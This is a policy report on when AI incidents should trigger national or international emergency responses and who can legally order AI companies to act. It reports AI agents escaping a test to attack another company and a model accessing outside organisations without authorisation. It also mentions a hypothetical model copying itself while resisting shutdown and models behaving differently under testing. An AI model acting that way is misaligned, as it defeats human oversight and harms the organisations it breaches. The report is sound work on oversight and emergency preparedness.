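2. Does existing law exclude it, as many AI laws exclude military uses? If so, discard it.
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, assess them together.
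5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help? Severe harm that is spreading across borders calls for escalation.
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share? If so, send an alert.

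Criterion 3 matters most in a fast emergency. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado justify it by arguing that there is little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the model to the harm. For example, a developer may know that thieves have copied its model but never learn what they did with it.

The team tried the criteria on ten incidents and classed five as escalations, two as alerts and three as discards. The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for harms that build up. At its peak, for example, X's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Any single image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity. The team escalated the case by treating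 the images as a cluster, but even then it scored no higher than 3 in any one category of harm on the scale's numerical descriptions. Scales based on deaths and financial losses do not measure humiliation or distress well.

Some harms are ongoing and have no clear starting point that could trigger an emergency response. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Treating that number as an emergency would mean a permanent state of emergency. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set limit. This would need agreed definitions and continuous data from several companies, and neither exists yet.

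The test is limited evidence because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged them, using published accounts. Officials in the first hours of an incident would know much less. The second criterion also led the team to discard a case of military AI targeting. That exclusion may suit a regulator, but a military system could cause the most dangerous kind of emergency.

### RAND's scheme for loss of control

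Somani and colleagues divide the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in all three. Detection depends mainly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. Models may behave differently when tested, and anyone can modify an openly released model and run it where its developer cannot monitor it. Companies' safety frameworks differ in their approach to escalation. Containment may fail if a system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

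The last point suggests a threshold based on how much longer people will be able to stop the system. In a loss of control, this is more urgent than the amount of damage done, which is what China's levels mostly measure. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's agents had taken over one of its internal services but had done no damage outside the company. A scale based on damage would have put that event near the bottom, while one based on the remaining ability to contain the agents would have put it much higher.

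Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, but they do not propose a threshold themselves. They also recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them.

### How the World Health Organization decides

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, separate the duty to warn from the power to declare an emergency. A government must assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours, using four questions:

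1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. For smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza, it must report even a single case, without using the questions. Arcadia's third criterion copies this list. A government can answer the questions without knowing whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so it can give warning before it has found the cause.

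The WHO's Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency. The legal test is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General consults the country concerned and an emergency committee of outside experts, but neither has a veto. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members were against it and six were in favour.

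A declaration lets the Director-General issue temporary recommendations. These expire after three months unless renewed, and governments may ignore them. Many governments ignored them after the COVID-19 declaration on 30 January 2020 and took strong measures only in March. Since September 2025 the Director-General has also been able to declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm.

### The health questions and the July 2026 incident

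Suppose American officials had asked an AI version of these questions on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | Reasons to answer yes | Reasons to answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the actual or potential harm serious? | Agents broke into a company that hosts AI models and data for many others | Nobody was hurt, and the immediate damage was limited |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | OpenAI had not expected its agents to escape the test and attack another company | The agents were pursuing a goal related to their task |
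| Is there a significant risk of spread to systems in other countries? | The agents had reached the internet and could attack outside systems | The attack had ended a week earlier |
| Is there a significant risk that other governments will restrict AI services or trade? | Governments might have blocked OpenAI's products as a precaution | The agents came from an internal test, so blocking public products would have done little |

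The answer about harm depends on how much potential harm counts. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, noted that the consequences were limited but that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The health questions cover potential impact, but only that of the event being assessed, and these agents were not operating in a hospital.

Experts also disagreed about how strange the event was. OpenAI called it "unprecedented". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward's explanation of why the agent acted is persuasive, but an event can have an understandable cause and still be unexpected, and this one should count as unexpected.

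The question about spread is the hardest to answer. The attack was over, but OpenAI did not shut down the last known copy of the models until 29 July, and on 20 July officials could not have been sure that no agents were active elsewhere. A cautious official would have answered yes. The answer on unexpectedness was also yes, and two yes answers are enough to require a warning to other governments.

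Under the same method, only the question about unexpectedness had a clear yes on 5 July. By 16 July, two answers could already have been yes, because Hugging Face knew that an unusually automated attacker had broken in and nobody knew where else it might be. Booth reports that the company went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. With suitable criteria and a national contact point, the company's report to the police could have led to an international warning four days before OpenAI found the link.

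An emergency declaration would have been harder to justify. By 20 July the victim had stopped the attack and the developer was cooperating, so a coordinated international response would have had little to do. The case was stronger between 9 and 13 July, when the agents were loose on the internet, but the people who could have recognised the danger did not know about it.

### The nuclear event scale

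The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 so that governments could explain the seriousness of an event to the public in consistent terms. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | Loss of a weak radioactive source |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: partial failure of emergency power |
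| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: fire that disabled safety systems |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: two workers killed by radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

Assessors rate an event's effects on people and the environment, the condition of the barriers inside the plant, and "defence in depth", meaning how many layers of protection failed. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. An event that harmed nobody can reach level 3 on defence in depth alone, as the Vandellòs fire did. An AI scale could likewise rate an agent's escape from a test environment by how many safeguards it defeated. The tenfold steps would be harder to copy, since AI harms have no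 common unit like a dose of radiation.

The country where the event happens assigns the rating, and its first rating may be far too low. Japan rated Fukushima at level 4 on 12 March 2011, raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April. The delay did not hold up the evacuation, because Japan had declared a nuclear emergency and begun moving people on 11 March under separate rules. Governments should also keep emergency decisions separate from public ratings for AI incidents, because they will often need to act before they have enough evidence to assign a rating.

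### What happened when officials rehearsed

No government has yet had to declare a large AI emergency, so some of the best evidence about how officials might behave comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of one of RAND's "Day After" exercises, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security.

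| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

The scenario began after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

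Attribution was the main obstacle in every run. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then prepare for Chinese action around Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. The government could not do all of these at once, and a wrong guess could have started a war with China when it needed China's help.

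Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They had more trouble with a general shutdown because they did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off, or what the economic effects would be. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of infrastructure sectors. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

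Other exercises found similar gaps. The programme ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in its first year or so, according to Girven, of RAND, using more than 1,400 hours of players' time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion project to build human-level AI within a year, while an American company says it has already succeeded. Players wanted a credible way to check the company's claim. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in a biological scenario wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, from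 the Canadian think tank CIGI, urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

Role-play is good at exposing missing information and missing plans. If four groups all ask which systems they can shut down and nobody can answer, the government probably has a real gap. Role-play cannot show how likely such a crisis is, or what a president would do with lives at stake. Only 17 of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former officials, and 11 of them were in the last run. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so it is unsurprising that players worried about attribution. The incompatibility of their responses is more informative. In the scenario, the attacker was identified after a week, but a real investigation might take longer or reach the wrong answer.

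### False alarms and late alarms

The WHO has faced criticism both for overreacting and for acting too late. It declared an emergency over swine flu in April 2009, and when the pandemic proved milder than feared, critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. In 2014 it waited until 8 August to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, more than four months after Guinea had confirmed the outbreak. By then, almost 1,000 people had died.

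Officials can weigh acting against waiting by estimating the probability *p* that the emergency is real, the cost *C* of acting if it is not, and the loss *L* that acting would prevent if it is. Acting is worthwhile on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a needless shutdown would cost $100 million and a timely one would prevent $9.9 billion of damage, officials should act at any probability above 1%. If a needless shutdown would cut off hospitals and cost $5 billion, they should wait until the probability is above about 34%.

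Those figures are invented, and officials will rarely know the real ones. But each measure still has its own threshold of evidence. Pausing an internal test disrupts little, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it. Disconnecting a data centre that hospitals use requires much better evidence. A government that recognises only two states, normal and emergency, would have to apply the same threshold to both measures, and would probably take the less disruptive ones too late.

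### Automatic triggers and judgement

American nuclear power plants rely largely on automatic triggers. Each plant has a list of instrument readings and equipment failures that correspond to levels of emergency. Once these signs are available, staff have 15 minutes to declare the matching level. They do not need a politician's permission, and they can also use their own judgement to declare an emergency when something dangerous is not on the list.

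A preset trigger saves time and makes it harder for a company or government to talk itself out of acting. Ideally, it would rely on facts that someone can check within an hour. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for financial firms, whose criteria include whether a computer failure affects over 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches at least two member states. They contrast these with the AI Act's reference to infringements of fundamental rights, which a lawyer might need weeks to assess.

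However, AI has nothing as dependable as a radiation monitor, and real emergencies will be rare. If an automatic test that is right 99% of the time were applied to 1,000 reports, one of them a real emergency, it would probably catch that one but would also flag about ten harmless incidents. An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose, and a company could learn to keep its incidents just below the threshold.

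Automatic triggers are best suited to steps that are easy to reverse. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, or a model accesses outside systems without authorisation, the company could automatically be required to pause the activity, preserve the evidence and call the national AI institute. People should decide whether to declare an emergency, and they should be free to declare one even when no trigger has been met.

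### Who should declare

Specialists are better placed than ministers to judge whether a model has escaped control, and they have less reason to worry about an election or a trade negotiation. But declaring an emergency also means deciding who will bear the burden of the response, and voters cannot remove a specialist who gets that wrong. Specialists may also have their own interests, especially since many of them have worked for the companies involved.

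Elected leaders can weigh those costs and answer for them, but they may not be available. On 11 March 2011, Fukushima's operator reported that it could no longer confirm cooling in two reactors, a condition that Japanese law treated as grounds for a nuclear emergency. The prime minister left partway through the discussion to meet other party leaders, and declared an emergency a little over two hours after the report. The delay made little difference to the reactors, but a similar delay could matter much more with software that copies itself.

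The WHO's arrangement suggests a compromise in which experts advise and one named official decides. For AI, a national institute could give a written assessment of the danger within a few hours, and a minister would then decide whether to declare an emergency. If the minister missed a fixed deadline, a short list of reversible measures would begin automatically and lapse after a few days unless the minister renewed them. The institute would later publish its advice, without security details, so that the legislature could see whether the minister had followed it.

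## Who can give orders to AI companies in a national emergency

Someone with legal authority has to order a company to act, because declaring an emergency does not by itself oblige it to do anything. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

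The Commerce Department probably had to rely on export law because no federal statute deals directly with dangerous AI models. The EU and China have rules for AI models, but wrote them mainly for ordinary regulation. Britain would use a general emergency law.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The president, with no agency clearly in charge of frontier models | National governments on security; the Commission on the AI Act | The prime minister and Cabinet | The party leadership and State Council for the worst events |
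| Who can compel a developer to hand over information? | The president, under the Defense Production Act | The Commission | Ministers, through emergency regulations | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
| Who can order a model withdrawn or a data centre shut down? | Commerce can restrict foreign access; nobody has a clear general power over either | The Commission for models on the EU market; national authorities for data centres | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Regulators for public AI services; the State Council for networks |
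| Who can review the order? | Federal courts, within narrow limits, and Congress | The EU's courts, or national courts for national orders | Parliament within seven days, and the courts | Higher authorities, and courts under party leadership |

### The United States

The president would lead the American response, but it is unclear which agency would do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the officials who know most about frontier models cannot give orders, and those with authority often cannot evaluate the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing models, but its agreements with companies are voluntary and its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked for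 Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations.

Other expertise is spread across agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) understands hacking, and the Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended a dedicated AI emergency unit, regular drills and a clearer division of duties. The White House's Super Intelligence Force might take on some of this work.

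Three older statutes could give the president some power over an AI company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other business and direct the use of materials, services and facilities. Its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could probably use the act to obtain computing capacity for a response. The act also lets the government demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one without waiting for Congress.

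The act is less suited to stopping a model. Commerce's rules allow directives that prohibit the use of particular services or facilities, but only to deal with shortages that affect national defence. A court might doubt that switching off a dangerous model is related to a shortage. Wilfully disobeying a priority or allocation order carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would not worry the head of a large AI company, though the prison term would.

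The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The act would be useful against a foreign group renting American servers to run a stolen model, but much less useful if an American model escaped from an American laboratory. The act also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the act would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

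Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the American law that comes closest to letting the government shut down the internet. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government can close or take over facilities for wire communication. These could include the cables and network equipment serving a data centre, but it is less clear whether they include the computers inside. In other national emergencies, the president can close radio stations and devices that emit radio waves, but not cable networks. An American company losing control of its AI would not normally count as a threat of war, and proclaiming one could alarm a rival government at a dangerous time.

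### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on evaluating frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

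All of this is voluntary. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the 30-day window and the voluntary framework, although others in the discussions wanted a mandatory one.

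The order would help in an emergency mainly by letting officials get to know a model before its release. It gives them no power to withdraw the model afterwards. The test for which models qualify covers only hacking, so it might miss a model that was dangerously good at biology or at evading its developer. However, the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce soon used one of them.

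### The export order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

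The legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to people from every country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, since the user only sends questions and receives answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. Export regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access.

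Commerce's best argument is probably that enough access to a model can transfer some of its abilities through distillation, in which someone asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the rules already exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

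The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Commerce did not publish its evidence or reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was proportionate.

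Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that by the end of June the government had allowed specific trusted partners to access the models. The government later withdrew the controls altogether. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

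On 23 June, a legal technology company sued over the order. Such challenges are difficult because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the law that ordinarily governs how courts review agency actions. A court can still consider whether Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The export order worked quickly, but a similar order might work less well next time. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users, it could have kept the model online for Americans, even if the model was dangerous in the United States too. Rozenshtein also warns that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An export order would also have done little about the July incident at OpenAI, because the agents were running inside the company.

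In peacetime, the federal government's most practical way to act against a data centre may be through a court. If AI agents have broken into other computers, prosecutors could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the servers running the agents. The prosecutors would need good reason to think that the servers contained evidence of a crime or had been used to commit one, which is harder to show if nobody intended the break-in.

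### The European Union

National governments would lead the EU's response to a security emergency. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments can coordinate with each other, the EU institutions and outside experts through the Council's crisis response arrangements, but these arrangements give nobody power over a company. The Commission keeps its authority over commercial models.

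Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, in roughly these steps:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information. A developer that supplies incorrect or misleading information can face a fine.
2. It evaluates the model, if the information is not enough or it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help.
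3. It may discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding promises to fix it.
4. It can request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that does not comply.

The act calls the fourth step a "request", but the fines make it more like an order. A company normally has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, though the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. The company can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

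The Commission has no similar power over data centres. Instead, the EU's main cybersecurity directive lets national authorities give large data centre and cloud companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. In an emergency, the Commission could therefore be dealing with the developer while several national agencies deal with the data centres it uses.

The AI Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test of the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported them in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the office sent formal requests for information because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The requests concern OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised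 access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal proceedings in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the decision may slip into January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

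*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. If its exemption for research and testing before release applies, the Commission has no authority over a laboratory accident until the model goes on sale.

There are also good arguments that the act applies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents ended up on Hugging Face, although OpenAI did not plan to test them there. The act also requires developers of the most powerful models to manage serious risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. The Commission's case is probably stronger for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released, than for the one that ran on an internal prototype. If the exemption does cover internal testing, the EU's main AI powers would not apply to the incidents that most resemble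 a loss of control.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law that lets officials order a frontier developer to withdraw a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In a crisis, the prime minister or another senior minister would normally chair COBR, the government's emergency committee, and one department would lead the response.

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which the prime minister will chair. A Cabinet committee has no legal power over companies, but its decisions bind the ministers who do. It could also ensure that those ministers discuss AI emergencies with specialists before one happens.

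The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the main source of emergency power. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to money, food, energy, communications or health services. The definition depends mostly on the damage threatened, so it can cover an AI emergency without mentioning AI. The act also applies when an emergency is about to happen, so ministers could act before a runaway model had hurt anyone.

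The monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. Ministers could use them to ban the use of a model, take control of a data centre and shut it down, or require a developer to hand over information. Ministers must first be satisfied that the need is urgent, that existing law may not be enough and that the measures are proportionate.

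Parliament and the courts can check these powers. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and a court can strike them down. Ministers did not use these powers even in the COVID-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new statute. An AI emergency might leave no time to pass a new statute, so the government should have draft regulations ready.

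### China

China's Cyberspace Administration can already give many of the orders an AI emergency would require. Under rules from 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must register those services and undergo a security assessment before launch. Regulators can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to supply technical help. They can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also arrange to block foreign services that break the rules.

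But these rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so, much like the EU's, they don't cover a model that a company is still developing and using internally. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also finds that China's current rules focus mostly on harmful content and security problems, and less on preventing catastrophes.

Several other bodies share authority over AI, according to the Asia Society:

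- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security and investigates cybercrime.
- The Ministry of State Security deals with intelligence and threats to the state.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans infrastructure, including data centres.
- The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks but cannot direct the other ministries.
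- The armed forces monitor AI through a separate system.

No single body has both the job of evaluating frontier risks and authority over the other bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, often presented as China's counterpart to the American and British institutes, is a network of research organisations and does not test models itself.

The national emergency plan of February 2025 could overcome these divisions, because it allows for a national command in the most severe events, with authority over every ministry involved. Warnings could reach the top leadership quickly through Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, who also has a senior role on the party commission that oversees the Cyberspace Administration. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council can also approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area during a major security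 incident.

China could therefore probably act faster than the other three once its leaders recognised an emergency. Recognition is the weaker point, because local officials and ministries might each treat an early warning as someone else's responsibility. A mistaken order is also less likely to be stopped. A company can sue the agency or ask a higher authority to reconsider, but the courts work under the party's leadership and are unlikely to overturn the order in a crisis.

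### Australia's missing category

Australia's crisis framework gives each listed hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and a national plan, but AI is not on the list. The National AI Plan of December 2025 says the government will handle AI incidents through this framework, but Open Forum argues that such incidents do not fit any existing category well. The closest category is cyber incidents, for which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

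This would work for some AI incidents. An AI agent that gets into a government health database has breached the confidentiality of its data, which is what the cyber plan is for. But a model that copied itself while resisting shutdown might not have breached anything in Australia, and officials could spend the first hours working out which minister was responsible.

Australia's critical infrastructure law covers data storage and processing companies and lets the government direct them in some serious incidents, but it does not treat the computers that train and run frontier models as a distinct source of risk. Open Forum wants the government to make clear that the law covers the companies running these computers, and to meet developers and data centre operators before a crisis. It also proposes a plan with options such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or isolating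 affected systems.

### One order in five jurisdictions

Suppose criminals are using an American company's model to break into hospital networks in several countries. The model runs in data centres in Virginia and Frankfurt. The company says its filters are good enough and refuses to withdraw the model. Each government decides to suspend it.

| Government | Likely order | What it would stop | What could continue |
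|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Commerce letter restricting foreign access | Use by foreigners, and by everyone if the company cannot separate them | Use by Americans |
| European Union | A Commission request to withdraw the model, and a German order to the Frankfurt data centre | Supply to EU customers, and perhaps the Frankfurt servers | The Virginia servers and customers elsewhere |
| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations banning the model | Use by British organisations and access through British networks | Use outside Britain |
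| China | An instruction to network operators to block the service | Most access from mainland China | Use outside mainland China |
| Australia | A direction under the cyber arrangements | Connections between the model and Australian infrastructure | Use outside Australia |

The American order would have the widest effect, because the company and many of its computers are in the United States. In June a single letter cut off access to two models worldwide on the day it arrived, including for customers in allied countries. A British or Australian order would mostly protect people at home. It could not stop criminals elsewhere from using the Virginia servers to attack a hospital in Manchester or Sydney. Those governments would need the US government to act or would have to persuade the company themselves.

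The EU has more influence than Britain or Australia because a company might withdraw a model everywhere to avoid losing the European market. But that would be the company's commercial decision, and the Commission cannot order it. By contrast, Beijing could shut down a Chinese company's own service, while other governments blocked it in their own countries. If the company had published the weights, as many Chinese developers do, none of these orders would cover every copy.

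Allied governments may resent depending on an American decision. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real cybersecurity concern. The Asia Society is more worried that other countries may consider Chinese open models because Washington cannot withdraw them. An order that removes one danger could therefore make later ones harder to contain. Governments could reduce that risk by giving allies notice and reasons, and by agreeing in advance which hospitals and other essential services could keep limited access.

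### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay two days before the June order that the US government have explicit power to block the deployment of a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

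Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November. The essay proposes legislation based on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.
5. Government and industry would control the pace of frontier development.

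VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that, under the plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. The power to block training matters for emergencies, since the July incident involved a prototype that OpenAI had not released. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

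Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He had made the same charge in August, according to Fortune (2026). Assessments and audits have fixed costs that a company with one family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models cannot. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process.

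This is a serious objection to audits and certification, especially if the rules cover small developers. It is much weaker against an emergency power to block a model, which costs a company almost nothing until the government uses it. Congress could also limit the law to the largest developers, as California did with its strictest duties. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, so a law narrow enough to spare start-ups might miss some of the danger.

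Sacks helped keep licensing out of the June executive order, but ten days later defended the export order against Anthropic as a last resort. The government had in effect imposed a licence on one company, without published standards and during a separate dispute with that company over military use. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

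An American law could adopt the limits in Britain's law. It would require the government to find a specific danger and give the company written reasons for any order, which would expire within days unless Congress or a court extended it. The company would have to comply while it challenged the order. A mistaken order could cost the company a week's revenue, but a government acting on a grudge would soon have to defend its evidence to a judge.

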